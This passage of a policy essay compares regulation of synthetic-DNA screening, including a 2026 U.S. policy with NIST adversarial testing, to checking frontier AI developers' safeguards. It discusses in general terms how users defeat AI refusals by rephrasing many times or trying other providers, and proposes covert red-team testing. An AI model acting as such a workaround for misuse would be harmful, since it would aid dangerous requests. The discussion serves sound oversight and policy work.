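The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed the letter. Their support is sensible, but it costs them fairly little because it is mainly DNA companies that pay for screening.

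### From guidance to a condition of funding

The government had already begun to pressure DNA companies through their customers. Under a White House framework of April 2024, researchers with federal life sciences funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement was late, and companies still faced a stricter stage of the old framework, due on 13 October 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the promised guidance for that stage had not appeared 11 days before the deadline.

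The new U.S. DNA screening policy came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, suppliers to federally funded researchers will have to use NIST-verified screening systems, check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test both the systems and the suppliers by trying to get past them, so it will no longer have to rely on companies' own claims. Researchers who break the rules could lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

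Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening of synthetic DNA real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy doesn't cover private laboratories that take no federal research money. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening requirements beyond federally funded research, but neither has become law.

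Foreign suppliers are another gap, since about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that rules on access to the American market could lead foreign companies to screen too, because they want American customers. A rule that applies only to buyers with federal grants gives them less reason to screen.

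### What carries over to frontier models

The DNA test is a strong argument for judging safeguards by attacking them. Anyone counting the companies that followed the consortium's protocol would have thought 13 of the 38 were well protected. Similarly, Tarn could follow all twenty of NIST's practices and still have a filter that a determined user can defeat in an afternoon.

Government testers already attack the safeguards of some frontier models, but usually with the developer's knowledge and help. The companies Esvelt tested didn't know about the test. In a similar exercise with AI, testers would open ordinary accounts and see whether Tarn's identity checks and monitoring caught them. This would test the staff and procedures as well as the filter. The testers would need the kind of "safe harbor" that NIST recommends.

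The EPA assessed each water utility, helped it plan improvements and then assessed it again, so its assistance also produced evidence of what had changed. CAISI could do the same with the developers it tests and publish the combined results. This would have the same weakness as the EPA's program, because the developers would also be volunteers.

AI also shares DNA synthesis's problem that someone refused by one supplier can try another. Suppose each DNA company independently refuses a dangerous order 95% of the time. Someone who tries all 38 companies would have an 86% chance of finding at least one that will ship. With five companies, the chance would be 23%.

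The small number of frontier developers is less reassuring than that arithmetic makes it look, for two reasons. A user can rephrase a request to a model hundreds of times, whereas one suspicious DNA order may be enough to prompt an investigation. Refusals by five careful companies also don't protect against a capable open-weight model from another developer.

### Where the comparison breaks down

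Most of the reasons given for missing data on the Cybersecurity Framework don't apply to frontier developers. Officials had to survey thousands of businesses, many of which lacked money and expertise. CAISI could question the five companies with testing agreements in a week of meetings, and those companies employ some of the best specialists in the field. They could refuse to answer, but a refusal would also be informative.

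The answers are harder to publish when there are so few developers. The EPA could report an average for 146 utilities without embarrassing any of them, but an average for five AI companies might reveal a lot about each. Secrecy also gives less protection against attackers. Monrad and colleagues want DNA policies to leave criminals unsure which suppliers might let an order through, but an attacker can try all the leading AI models because there are only a handful.

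The incentives also differ. A water utility that follows the Cybersecurity Framework protects its own pumps and computers, so it benefits directly. An AI developer that stops a user from making a poison mostly protects other people, as a DNA company does when it refuses an order. DNA screening is therefore the closer comparison, and the less encouraging one. However, a well-known AI company has more to lose from a scandal than an obscure DNA supplier, which may partly make up for the weaker incentive.

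Another difference is that research grants give the government influence over the laboratories that buy DNA, while frontier AI developers earn most of their money from other sources. The government could instead refuse to buy AI models whose safeguards have not passed a test. That might influence companies that want federal contracts, but it would have little effect on those that don't sell to the American government.

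The biggest difference between frontier AI and these fields is how fast AI changes. Thirteen years passed between the first DNA guidance and its revision in 2023, and the new policy requires a review only every four years. On that schedule, a guideline for frontier models would be older than almost every model it covered. Even the EPA's cycle of an assessment and two follow-ups would be difficult, because Tarn might have replaced its model before the second visit. The gap UK AISI measured between two systems released six months apart suggests that measurements can go out of date quickly.

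Officials could address this by measuring each major release rather than surveying the industry every few years. One useful feature of the new DNA policy is that NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them. Under a guideline for AI developers, companies could likewise provide the same kinds of evidence each year while testers kept changing the attacks.
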